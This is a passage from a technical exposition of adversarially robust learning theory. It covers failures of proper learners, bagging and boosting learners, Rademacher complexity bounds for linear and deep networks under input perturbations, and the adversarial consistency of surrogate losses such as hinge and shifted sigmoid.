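The construction extends to m inputs with 2^m classifiers, one for every subset of the inputs, each using points that no other classifier uses. V stays at 1, while the adversarial VC dimension is at least m. Because a ball contains infinitely many points, m can be arbitrarily large. The robust mistakes on these m inputs can match any pattern of random signs, so the adversarial Rademacher complexity is ½ and the bound from the first section is vacuous.

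Montasser and colleagues add a second step to prove that learning itself fails. They take 3m inputs and keep only the classifiers that make robust mistakes on exactly m of them. The data are uniform over 2m of these inputs, but the learner isn't told which. One classifier in the class makes all its robust mistakes on the other m inputs, so its robust error is zero.

After m examples, the learner has seen at most m different inputs. Every classifier it can pick fails on m of the 3m inputs, and the safest choice is one that fails only on inputs the learner hasn't seen. But at least half of the unseen inputs are among the 2m that the data is drawn from. On average, at least m/2 of the failures fall on those 2m inputs, so the robust error is at least 1/4. With m = 10, at least 184,756 classifiers have no robust training mistakes, and only one of them has a robust error of zero.

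Learners with up to m examples fail on this class. To extend the failure to every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine one such class for each m. Each class has its own inputs, and its classifiers answer −1 at the original inputs of all the other classes. The combined class still has V = 1. For every n, there is a data distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

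Changing the selection criterion doesn't help, because the argument covers every proper learner, meaning every learner that must output a member of the class. A smoother loss or a penalty on large weights would therefore fail too. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls, but the classifiers are unusual because they err at isolated points. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any specific neural network architecture behaves this way.

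### Linear classifiers and finite perturbation sets

Linear classifiers don't have this problem. An attack of size ε lowers the margin y(w·x − b) by an amount t that depends on w but not on x, as in the three-coordinate example. The classifier is robust on an example exactly when that example's margin exceeds t.

Linear classifiers can't produce every pattern of robust mistakes on d + 2 examples in d dimensions. The vectors yᵢ(xᵢ, −1) have d + 1 coordinates, so some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights aᵢ that aren't all zero. The same weighted sum of the margins is then zero for every linear classifier. We can flip the signs of all the weights if necessary so that they add up to at least zero. If a classifier were robust on exactly the examples with positive aᵢ, only their margins would exceed t, so the weighted sum of the margins would be greater than t·Σaᵢ, which is at least zero.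 But that sum is zero, so no linear classifier produces this pattern.

The adversarial VC dimension is therefore at most d + 1, the ordinary VC dimension, and Cullina and colleagues prove that it equals d + 1 for every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1. If the adversary can instead change j of the coordinates without limit, those coordinates become useless to a robust classifier, and the dimension falls to d + 1 − j.

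Robust minimisation also works if the adversary has only finitely many options. In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) allow at most k altered versions of each input. They treat the worst-case loss as the maximum of k ordinary losses and bound the Rademacher complexity of such maxima. The resulting excess error is of order √(V·k·log k / n), so the number of examples needed grows as k log k.

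Counting labellings gives a much smaller factor. A set of n inputs has at most nk altered versions, and a class of VC dimension V can label nk points in at most (e·n·k/V)^V ways. Each labelling determines which inputs have robust mistakes, so all 2^n patterns of mistakes can occur only if 2^n ≤ (e·n·k/V)^V. This limits n to order V·log k. For k = 1,000, the limit is about 15V, whereas k log k is in the thousands. Montasser credits a 2022 version of the work by Attias and colleagues with a bound that grows as log k. Proper learners cannot avoid some dependence on k, since the failing construction works whenever each perturbation set can hold enough private points.

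For images, even log k is large. If an adversary may shift each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 whole steps, each value has up to 17 options and k can reach 17^3072. The limit is then about 12,600 times V, which is finite but far too large to explain why a network would generalise from 50,000 images.

### Combining classifiers by vote

In the construction with 3m inputs, a majority vote among any three different classifiers makes no robust mistakes, because at most one of them labels any given point −1 and so the vote is +1 everywhere. The vote is not a member of the class, and a learner that may output predictors outside the class is called improper. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class with finite V and every choice of perturbation sets, some improper learner succeeds.

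Their learner assumes at first that some classifier in the class has no robust errors. It runs robust minimisation on every group of training examples of a fixed size of order V, which gives a finite pool of classifiers. The training examples may have infinitely many perturbed versions, but the classifiers in the pool can produce only finitely many combinations of right and wrong answers, so the learner keeps one perturbed point for each combination.

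For any weighting of these points, some classifier in the pool has a weighted error below 1/3. By ordinary VC theory, there is a small group of the points such that any classifier in the class that labels the whole group correctly has a weighted error below 1/3. The pool contains a classifier trained on exactly the training examples that the group's points came from, and it is correct on all perturbations of those examples, including the points in the group.

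Boosting turns these mediocre classifiers into a good one. It picks a classifier from the pool, raises the weight of the points that the classifier gets wrong, and repeats. The chosen classifiers then vote. At least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every perturbation of every training example, so the majority vote makes no robust training mistakes.

That alone proves nothing about new data. The guarantee comes from sample compression, the fact that a few training examples determine the whole vote. If k examples determine it, the other n − k act as a fresh test set. A vote with robust error above r gets all of them right with probability at most (1 − r)^(n−k), and there are at most n^k ways to choose the k examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is therefore at most

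(k·ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

For n = 50,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.2%. It does not depend on the adversarial VC dimension, which is why the learner can succeed where robust minimisation fails.

The size of k depends on how many classifiers vote. A random selection of order V* classifiers is enough to keep the majority correct. Here V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers for which suitable inputs produce every combination of labels. Each classifier is built from order V examples, so k is of order V·V* and the robust error is of order V·V*·log(n)/n. For linear classifiers V* is of order V, but in general it can be almost as large as 2^(V+1), so the number of examples needed can be exponential in V. The learner also runs robust minimisation about n^V times. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the learner first finds the largest part of the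 training set that some classifier fits robustly, and its excess error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

According to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), studies of semi-supervised robust learning, where some inputs have no labels, found similar upper bounds. One of these studies is by Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022).

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner made the task easier in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022). The adversary attacks within radius r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier against the larger radius (1 + γ)r. The required number of examples then grows almost linearly with V. The best such bound that Montasser cites, from 2025, also grows with the number of input coordinates and with log(1 + 1/γ), so it gets worse as the two radii approach each other. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that, even with tolerance, proper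 learning remains impossible for some classes with V = 1, though a tolerant form of robust minimisation works under extra conditions on the geometry.

### Bagging removes the exponential factor

The 2026 results of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri, from the previous section, need no tolerance. Both use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the training set and combines their predictions by majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability ½, run robust minimisation on the kept examples, and take the majority vote of the resulting classifiers over all possible subsets.

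In their proof, they leave out one training example at a time and test whether the adversary can fool the vote trained on the others at that example. Suppose the adversary succeeds for q of the n examples. For each of these q examples, fix one perturbation that fools the vote trained without it. Now train a classifier on a random subset of all n examples. The classifier is right at an example's fixed perturbation if the subset contains that example, and wrong there at least half the time if it doesn't. Each fixed perturbation therefore fools at least a quarter of all the classifiers, so at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more of them.

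A classifier can only be wrong at a fixed perturbation if its subset omitted the example. The chance of omitting a given set of q/5 examples is 2^(−q/5). Since the perturbations are fixed, the ordinary VC dimension limits the number of different error patterns on them to (e·q/V)^V for q above V. Hence

1/16 ≤ (e·q/V)^V · 2^(−q/5)

The inequality is false once q exceeds 60V, because the exponential side grows faster. A new example is statistically no different from one left out, so the vote's average robust error is at most 60V/n, which is 1.2% when V = 10 and n = 50,000.

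The majority vote works because the adversary must fool half of the classifiers with the same perturbation. Against a single classifier, the adversary can choose a perturbation that exploits a weakness the others don't share. Every classifier has such a weakness in the construction where choosing a single classifier fails.

When no classifier in the class is perfect, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner has an excess error of order √(V/n), and Montasser's is larger by a logarithmic factor. No learner can beat these rates for all perturbation sets, because ordinary classification is the special case where B(x) contains only x.

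Hanneke and Shaeiri also identify classes for which a proper learner is enough. In these classes, there is a number k such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some single classifier in the class matches the collection's majority vote at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with it. The learner can output that classifier instead of the vote, with robust error of order k·V·log(k)/n. No finite k satisfies this condition for the construction on which proper learners fail.

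Bagging requires many training runs. On the order of V* runs are enough for Montasser's learner, and he proves that some classes need that many. For every V, there are such classes with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1. On these classes, any learner that runs robust minimisation fewer than V* times can have a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. For V = 10, that means 2,047 runs, whereas ordinary classification needs only three.

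The counting proof also depends on exact robust minimisation, where each classifier is right at every perturbation of every example it trained on, and an imperfect attack can't ensure this. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting, in which robust error rises on test data during training while it keeps falling on the training data.

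### When the VC dimension is infinite

A finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning but isn't necessary. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier and the adversary may replace any input with any other. The VC dimension is infinite, but only a constant classifier can be robust, so the learner just has to choose between "always +1" and "always −1". If one of the two has no robust errors, the learner can tell which from a single example.

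For such classes, a learner may need access to the perturbation sets of inputs outside its training data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, show this with pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative, and a third point between each pair. A coin toss decides whether the third point belongs to the perturbation set of the positive input or the negative one. Every classifier in the class labels the pairs correctly, and the class allows every labelling of the third points. A learner given all the perturbation sets can label each third point correctly without any training examples. A learner given only the perturbation sets of its training examples, as in adversarial training, can only guess for every other pair, so for some outcome of the coin tosses its robust error is at least 1/6.

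The same work constructs a learner that is close to the best possible for every class and every choice of perturbation sets. It considers all data sets of n examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust mistakes. Two of these data sets conflict if they differ in a single example, with opposite labels, and some point z belongs to the perturbation sets of both differing examples. A learner that has seen the n − 1 shared examples and receives z can't tell which data set is the true one, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. Each data set has some number of examples on which the rules choose against it in at least one conflict, and the learner uses the rules that make the largest such number as small as possible. Given 2n − 1 examples, this learner has a worst-case average robust error at most four times that of any learner given n examples.

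Montasser and colleagues use these conflicts to define a dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. For a perfectly learnable problem, the number of examples needed is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors. They conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times V, which Montasser's bagging result now confirms. It can be far smaller than V, as in the example with every possible classifier, but computing it may involve infinitely many data sets. They also proposed a simpler dimension that counts conflicts without rules to settle them. It is still not known whether this simpler dimension gives the right number of examples for each class and perturbation set.

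## Why do standard complexity bounds break for worst-case losses, and how were they repaired?

The usual methods for bounding the Rademacher complexity of a network compare networks with different weights on the same training inputs. In adversarial training, the inputs change with the weights, because the worst perturbation of an example depends on the classifier under attack. This problem can be solved for linear classifiers because a formula gives their worst perturbation. Deep networks have no such formula, and until 2022 nobody had bounded the adversarial Rademacher complexity of networks with more than two layers.

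### Linear classifiers

Suppose an adversary may shift x by any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The shift can lower the margin y(w·x) by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. For the ℓ∞ attack, q is 1 and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the three-coordinate example. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q

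For any loss that falls as the margin grows, the worst-case loss is the loss at the worst-case margin. Khim and Loh (2019) note in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* that minimising the average worst-case hinge loss is then a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the exact minimum.

The ramp loss has a slope of at most 1/γ. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, a standard result, the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the margins, so it is enough to bound the margins. That means averaging, over random signs σ,

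max over w of [ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) − s·ε‖w‖_q ], where s = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ

Without the second term, this would be the ordinary complexity. The penalty ε‖w‖_q is the same for every example, so the signs affect it only through their average, s. When s is positive, the second term is largest at w = 0, where it contributes nothing. When s is negative, it is largest at the greatest permitted ‖w‖_q and contributes |s|·ε times that norm. By symmetry, negative values of s account for half of the average of |s|, which is at most 1/√n. The adversary therefore adds at most

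ε · max‖w‖_q / (2√n)

This is the term in Khim and Loh's bound. Yin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the ℓ∞ attack, showing that the adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary complexity and at least a constant times the added term. One can prove the first inequality by pairing each pattern of signs with its opposite, and using the best ordinary weights w for one pattern and −w for the other. Both weight vectors have the same norm, so the penalty raises one total by as much as it lowers the other. The average over the pair therefore equals the ordinary value, and choosing the weights to account for the penalty cannot lower it.

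The bound's dependence on the number of dimensions d comes from how the weights are limited. Khim and Loh limit ‖w‖_q directly, so d does not appear explicitly in their bound. If w instead has Euclidean length at most W, the sum of its absolute weights can reach W√d, and the added term for the ℓ∞ attack grows as √d. Limiting the sum of absolute weights removes this growth. Yin and colleagues report that penalising this sum reduced adversarial generalisation error in their MNIST experiments.

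The effect of the √d factor depends on the length of the inputs. If every input has length 1 whatever the dimension, the adversary's term eventually dominates as d grows. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so its length can reach √3072, or about 55, while an attack with ε = 8/255 moves it by at most 1.74. Both limits grow as √d, so their ratio stays the same at higher resolution.

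### Why the arguments for deep networks fail

A network with l layers computes

f(x) = W_l ρ(W_{l−1} ρ(⋯ρ(W₁x)))

where each W_j is a matrix of weights and ρ is an activation function applied to every coordinate, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One way to bound its ordinary complexity is layer peeling. Suppose the norm of W_j is at most M_j. For given lower layers, the best last layer can multiply the signed sum of their outputs by at most M_l. Removing the activation costs a factor of 2. What remains is the complexity of networks with l − 1 layers on the same training inputs, so

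Rad(l layers) ≤ 2M_l · Rad(l − 1 layers)

Repeating the step down to the first layer, which is linear, gives a bound of order r·2^l·M₁⋯M_l/√n, where r is the length of the longest training input. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced the factor 2^l to √l, according to a 2026 paper on deep networks by Xiao and colleagues.

Now suppose an adversary can change each coordinate of an input by up to ε = 0.1. Let the input be x = (1, 1) with label +1, and let the first layer have two units that output ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The worst input is (0.9, 1.1) if the last layer has weights (2, −1), but (1.1, 0.9) if it has weights (−1, 2). The first layer is identical in both networks, but the adversary feeds it different inputs. After peeling off the last layer, the remaining expression therefore still contains inputs chosen against the full network. The adversarial complexity of the shorter network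 is defined with inputs chosen against the shorter network, so peeling no longer reduces the full network's complexity to the shorter network's.

Covering arguments have the same dependence. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within distance ζ of one on the list, measured on the training examples. If the list has N members with values between 0 and 1, its Rademacher complexity is at most √(2 ln N / n), and the complexity of the whole class is at most ζ higher. Dudley's integral tightens this bound by combining covers at many distances.

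Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, identify the covering bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published in 2017 as the tightest of its kind for ordinary networks. It depends on a way of replacing each weight matrix by a sparse one, known as Maurey's lemma. Let the absolute entries of W add up to at most a, and let X be the matrix whose columns are the inputs to the layer. W is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry, equal to a or −a. Draw k of these at random with the right probabilities and average them. The product of this average with X typically differs from WX by at most ab/√k, where b is the square root of the sum of squared entries of X. At least one such average must therefore be that close. For an m × d matrix there are at most (2dm)^k averages to list, so a cover at distance ζ needs

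ln N ≤ ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉ · ln(2dm)

The width of the layer affects the bound only through a logarithm, apart from any effect it has on a and b. Bartlett and colleagues then cover the network one layer at a time, starting with the first. Once they have chosen a stand-in for the first layer, its outputs are fixed and serve as the inputs X for the second layer, and so on.

With an adversary, the inputs X are not known when the covering starts at the first layer, because the worst inputs depend on the weights of every layer above it, which have not been covered yet. Two nearby networks also have different worst inputs, so comparing their worst-case losses no longer means comparing their outputs at the same point.

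### Comparing two networks at one perturbed input

Xiao and colleagues solve the comparison problem with what they call an intermediate adversarial example. Fix a training example and let g₁ and g₂ be the losses of two networks as functions of the perturbed input x′. Their lemma states that some point x̄ in the perturbation set satisfies

|max g₁ − max g₂| ≤ |g₁(x̄) − g₂(x̄)|

Let x̄ be the worst input for whichever network has the higher worst-case loss. If that is the first network, then g₁(x̄) = max g₁. The second network's loss at x̄ can't exceed its own maximum, so g₂(x̄) ≤ max g₂. Subtracting gives max g₁ − max g₂ ≤ g₁(x̄) − g₂(x̄). If the second network has the higher loss, the same argument works with the names swapped. For example, if the worst-case losses are 0.85 and 0.80, the second network's loss at the first network's worst input is at most 0.80, so the two losses at that input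 differ by at least 0.05.

The proof assumes only that each loss attains its maximum on the perturbation set. It is useful for deep networks because it does not require finding x̄. If a bound on the difference between two networks holds throughout the perturbation set, it also bounds the difference between their worst-case losses.

Such a bound exists when the two networks' weights are close. We can turn one network into the other by replacing one layer at a time. If the two versions of layer j are at distance δ_j, replacing one with the other changes the output by at most δ_j times the norm limits of the other layers times the length of the input. For Euclidean perturbations, that length is at most r + ε everywhere in the perturbation set. The sum of these layer-by-layer bounds limits the total difference in output, so a cover of the weight matrices gives a cover of the worst-case losses.

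Covering all matrices with h_j·h_{j−1} entries and norm at most M_j takes at most (3M_j/δ_j)^(h_j·h_{j−1}) of them. Dudley's integral then yields an adversarial Rademacher complexity of order

(r + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁⋯M_l / √n

Here h is the width of the widest layer and M_j bounds the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The bound has the same form for ℓp attacks with p up to 2, if r is measured in the ℓp norm. For an ℓ∞ attack, the general theorem replaces r + ε with √d times the sum of ε and the largest input coordinate.

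The factor h√l is the square root of the number of weights, because the cover has to allow for every weight separately. With a million weights and 50,000 training examples, √(weights/n) is about 4.5. The bound multiplies this by the norms, the input length and a constant in the twenties, so it exceeds 1 for any practical network unless the norms are tiny.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (r + ε)·M₁⋯M_l/√n for a suitable activation function and data set. They use the identity as the activation and let each layer j after the first multiply a single number by M_j. The network then acts as a linear classifier whose weight vector can have norm up to M₁⋯M_l, so the lower bound for linear classifiers applies. Any bound that covers all activation functions and data sets must therefore include the product of norms. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of h√(l log l).

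### Covering the attacks instead

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, replace the changing inputs with a fixed grid of perturbations. They assume that the loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the perturbation, so a sufficiently fine grid contains, for every network, a perturbation whose loss is within ζ/2 of the true maximum. Applying every grid perturbation to every training example produces a much larger training set whose inputs do not depend on the weights, so ordinary covering bounds apply to it.

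The grid can grow exponentially with the dimension d of the perturbations, but for many classes the complexity depends only on the square root of the logarithm of the training set's size, so the bound grows by a factor of about √d. This factor is large for images, as log k was in the counting argument for k permitted perturbations.

The grid works better when the attack has few degrees of freedom. Mustafa and colleagues consider rotations and shears of an image. A 2 × 2 matrix describes these, so the grid has four dimensions regardless of the number of pixels. Their method also covers attacks that do more than add a small vector to the input. For linear classifiers under the ℓ∞ attack, however, its bound depends on d, while the bound from the closed formula depends on √d.

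Both groups describe their result as the first bound for the true worst-case loss of deep networks. Xiao and colleagues circulated a version of their bound in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2026. *Bridging the Gap* places it ahead of the bound by Mustafa and colleagues. The paper also calculates that for deep networks the grid adds a factor of at least √(ld) to the ordinary bound.

### Matching the ordinary bound

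To remove these extra factors, Xiao and colleagues returned to sparse matrices in *Bridging the Gap*. They define a uniform cover, a list of weight matrices that contains a close approximation to every permitted matrix, whatever inputs the adversary sends to the layer. They then use the intermediate adversarial example to show that when two networks are close, their worst-case losses are close too.

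The published proof is circular. The definition allows the stand-in for W to depend on the inputs, but these inputs are the intermediate adversarial examples, which depend on the stand-in. Sparsifying W instead of the product WX removes the circularity. Some average of k single-entry matrices lies within a/√k of W in Frobenius norm, so its outputs lie within ab/√k of the outputs of W for all inputs of total size b, including any that the adversary picks later. Since k is the same as before, the bound still holds up to constants.

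The resulting robust generalisation gap for the ramp loss is, up to logarithms and the usual confidence term, of order

r̃ · s₁⋯s_l / (γ√n) · ( Σⱼ (aⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here s_j limits the spectral norm of W_j (the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector), a_j limits the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and r̃ is the length of the longest perturbed input. Replacing r̃ with r gives the ordinary bound. For an ℓ∞ attack, r̃ can be as large as r + ε√d. Yin and colleagues had already shown that some dependence on ε√d is necessary, because for networks with a limited product of spectral norms, the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times that limit times ε√(d/n).

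The adversarial bound matches the first version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues. Their second version replaces a_j, the sum of the matrix's absolute entries, with the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows, which is never larger. *Bridging the Gap* calls the difference minor because the two norms are close. They are close for a sparse matrix, but if all entries have the same size, a_j is larger by a factor of the square root of the row length, which is about 23 for a row of 512 weights. The bound for a dense network under attack can therefore still be much higher than the best ordinary bound.

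Work from December 2025 extends bounds of this kind to transformers, the networks behind language models, though only in a simplified regression setting.

### What bounds on surrogate losses prove

Before these repairs, researchers bounded the complexity of an inner surrogate instead of the worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues dismiss this approach in both papers because it cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. They are right about the gap, but how much this matters depends on whether the surrogate lies above or below the worst-case loss.

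Khim and Loh use a surrogate that lies above it. Their tree transform lets the adversary choose a separate perturbation for every path through the network, where a real adversary must choose one perturbation for all paths. The extra freedom can only raise the loss, and each path then has a closed-form worst case, as in a linear classifier. Write u for the resulting loss, U for the class of such losses and Uₙ(f) for the average over the training set. The ordinary theorem, applied to U, gives

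R(f) ≤ average of u over D ≤ Uₙ(f) + 2·Rad(U) + 3C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

This inequality is a valid upper bound on robust risk, and so on robust error if the loss is never below the mistake count. Every term is computable or has a known bound. Xiao and colleagues write it out in an appendix to the 2026 paper. Their remaining objections are that practitioners do not train on Uₙ(f) and that the result does not describe the difference between robust risk on training and test data.

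Subtracting the empirical robust risk from both sides shows what is missing:

R(f) − Rₙ(f) ≤ [Uₙ(f) − Rₙ(f)] + 2·Rad(U) + 3C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The bracketed term is how much the surrogate overestimates the worst-case loss on the training set, and it does not shrink as n grows. In the three-coordinate example, the crude certificate gave 0.90 for a true worst-case loss of 0.85. If every training example were like that one, the term would stay at 0.05 with any amount of data, even if the true gap went to zero. So the surrogate's complexity alone doesn't bound the robust generalisation gap, but a user who only wants to know how often the classifier will fail under attack doesn't need to know that gap.

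The main difficulty with the tree transform is that it is loose. It gives each path through the network its own perturbation, so a network with two hidden layers of two units has four perturbations, and one with ten hidden layers of 100 units has 10²⁰. Mustafa and colleagues object that the looseness grows exponentially with depth, which can make the bound vacuous for deep networks. The bound's complexity term grows only as the square root of the depth, apart from the product of weight norms, so the proof has moved the difficulty from the sampling error into the training loss.

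Yin and colleagues use a different surrogate that also lies above the worst-case loss. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and relies on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. They bound robust error by the share of training examples whose certified margin is at most γ, plus complexity terms. If the sum of the absolute first-layer weights is bounded, those terms contain no explicit power of d. This is again a complete guarantee for the classifier, but it is informative only if the certified margins are large enough.

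The FGSM loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so an upper bound on its average over new data does not limit the robust risk. Suppose a network misclassifies every input when it is shifted by ε/2 in the FGSM direction, but classifies it correctly when it is shifted by ε. FGSM takes the full step, so it finds no errors on the training set or on new data. The generalisation gap of the FGSM loss could then be zero even though the robust error is 100%.

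Gao and Wang's bound for this loss also requires the gradient's size to be at least some κ > 0 at every input, and κ appears in the denominator. The ramp loss violates this condition wherever the margin exceeds γ, because it is flat there. Mustafa and colleagues also object that such an analysis assumes the learner knows which attack the adversary will use.

### What a bound far above 1 can explain

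For the VGG networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the norm-based bounds exceed 10⁹. Such bounds shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so reducing one from 10⁹ to 0.1 would take 10²⁰ times as many examples, even if the weight norms did not grow. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation and add that ordinary norm-based bounds have the same problem.

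The bounds show that the adversarial complexity of networks with limited weights goes to zero as n grows. With enough data, exact minimisation of the ramp loss over the perturbation sets therefore comes close to the lowest robust risk in the class, though a real network may need an astronomically large sample. For the class with VC dimension 1 in the previous section, the adversarial complexity stayed at ½ however much data the learner had, because classifiers could err at isolated points. Networks with limited weights can't do this while keeping a margin. If the product of the norms is M and the activation has a slope of at most 1, a score of γ cannot fall below zero within a distance of γ/M.

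It is harder to explain why robustness generalises worse than ordinary accuracy. *Bridging the Gap* concludes that the complexity of the two kinds of generalisation is nearly identical. For the same weights and margin, the robust bound is larger than the standard one only by a factor of r̃/r. If the longest CIFAR-10 training image has half the greatest possible length, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 raises the bound by about 6%. That is too small to explain the 49-point gap between robust training and test accuracy in the early CIFAR-10 network.

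The 2026 paper gives two explanations. The first, which its measurements support, is that adversarial training produces larger weight norms relative to the margins. The second is a factor in the adversarial bound that does not depend on the training algorithm and that Xiao and colleagues call unavoidable. They compare (r + ε)h√(l log l) for robust generalisation with r√l for ordinary generalisation, but most of the difference comes from the choice of proof rather than from the adversary. At ε = 0 the two tasks are the same, yet the first expression is still larger by a factor of h√(log l), because its proof covers every weight separately. The matching bound from 2024 does not have this factor.

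Similar upper bounds also do not show that the tasks are equally hard, since one bound may be much looser than the other. An example is Schmidt and colleagues' model of two Gaussian clouds, with d = 10,000, σ = 6.5, ε = ¼ and linear classifiers whose weight vectors have length 1. A typical input has length 658, and the best classifier has an average margin of 100, or 75 under attack. With γ set to these averages, the complexity bound is about 6.6/√n for ordinary classification and 8.9/√n for robust classification. The bounds fall to 0.1 at about 4,300 and 8,000 examples respectively, and both numbers grow as √d.

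In any dimension d, one example is actually enough for an ordinary error of about 1%, while the number needed for robust classification grows roughly as √d. The bound therefore grows at about the right rate for the robust task but at the wrong rate for the ordinary one. The two bounds are close here because the ordinary bound does not reflect how easy ordinary classification is.

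## Does minimising a smooth loss also minimise robust error?

Minimising a smooth loss doesn't always minimise robust error. Even with unlimited data and a perfect attack, classifiers can get arbitrarily close to the minimum robust risk for hinge or cross-entropy loss and still have a robust error of 100% on data where 50% is possible.

Under these assumptions the sampling error and the inner gap are both zero, so any failure to minimise robust error must come from the classification surrogate. The organising inequality still guarantees a low robust error when the robust risk is near zero. But if the classes overlap after the adversary perturbs the inputs, the lowest possible robust risk is well above zero, and the inequality doesn't determine which classifier near that minimum has the lowest robust error.

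### Why convex losses work without an adversary

Write the loss as φ(margin), where φ is continuous, never increases, and falls to zero for large margins. Fix an input x whose label is +1 with probability η. If the classifier gives it the score a, the average loss at x is

C(η, a) = ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a)

For η = 0.8, the expected hinge loss is 1.6 at a = −1, 1 at a = 0, and 0.4, its minimum, at a = 1. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is cross-entropy for two classes, and its expected value is lowest at a = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Both scores are positive, which is the correct sign for an input usually labelled +1. Since the classifier may take any value at any input, minimising the overall risk means minimising C at each input separately, so the classifier has the correct sign at every input. When η = ½, the logistic loss is lowest at a = 0, where the sign is arbitrary, but the choice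 doesn't affect the error because either label is wrong half the time.

A loss is calibrated if minimising it at a single input gives the right label there. It is consistent if, for every data distribution, minimising its expected value also minimises the classification error. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) restate the known result that the two properties are equivalent in ordinary classification. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero has both properties exactly when its slope there is negative, as it is for hinge and logistic loss.

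With an adversary, the scores can no longer be chosen one input at a time, because the worst-case loss at x depends on the scores throughout B(x), and each point of B(x) also belongs to the perturbation sets of other inputs. Raising the score at one point helps nearby positive examples and hurts nearby negative ones. The sign of the score now also matters where η = ½. If such a region contains scores of both signs, the adversary can move each example to a point with the wrong sign.

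### A ball on which hinge loss fails

Suppose the two classes are equally common and both are uniform on the ball of radius ε around the origin. The inputs then carry no information about the labels, and a constant classifier achieves the lowest possible robust error, 50%. Now take the score

fₙ(x) = 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n

Every input in the ball is within ε of the centre and of points other than the centre. The adversary moves a positive example to the centre, where the score is −1/n, and a negative example to any other point within reach, where the score is 1/n. The margin is −1/n in both cases, so for every n the robust error is 100% and the robust risk is φ(−1/n).

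For hinge loss, φ(−1/n) is 1 + 1/n, so with n = 1,000 the classifier has a robust risk of 1.001, even though the adversary can fool it on every example. This is close to the minimum of 1, because robust risk is at least ordinary risk, and at η = ½ the average hinge loss is at least 1 for any score. The constant score 1/n reaches the minimum and has a robust error of 50%.

Meunier and colleagues used a simpler version with both classes at a single point. Frank and Niles-Weed spread the classes over a ball in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, also by Frank, gives the version with radius ε.

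An ordinary linear score w·x with a very short weight vector fails in the same way, so the failure doesn't require the odd point at the centre or artificial classifiers like the ones that err at isolated points in the class with VC dimension 1. The linear score's boundary passes through the centre of the ball, so the adversary can push practically every input across it, and the robust error is 100%. The attack lowers each margin by ε‖w‖ (for Euclidean perturbations), which makes the robust hinge risk 1 + ε‖w‖. This tends to 1 as w shrinks. Limiting the size of a network's weights doesn't prevent this failure, because it occurs at small weights.

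### Which losses are consistent under attack

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss φ is adversarially consistent exactly when

the least value over a of (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 is below φ(0)

No convex loss satisfies this condition, because convexity makes the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) at least φ(0) for every a. Hinge, logistic and exponential loss therefore all fail it.

Some non-convex losses also fail. For the sigmoid loss, φ(a) = 1/(1 + e^a), the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is ½ for every a, which equals φ(0). Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting the loss to the right, to 1/(1 + e^(a−τ)) with τ > 0. For τ = 1, φ(0) is 0.73 and the average falls towards 0.5 as a moves away from zero in either direction. They proved that these shifted losses are calibrated under attack and conjectured that they are consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed.

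The ramp loss from the first section, also known as the ρ-margin loss, satisfies the condition too. Here ρ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. The average is 1 at a = 0 and ½ when |a| ≥ ρ. On the ball, fₙ has a robust ramp risk of 1, but a constant score of ρ has a risk of ½, so fₙ is no longer close to the minimum.

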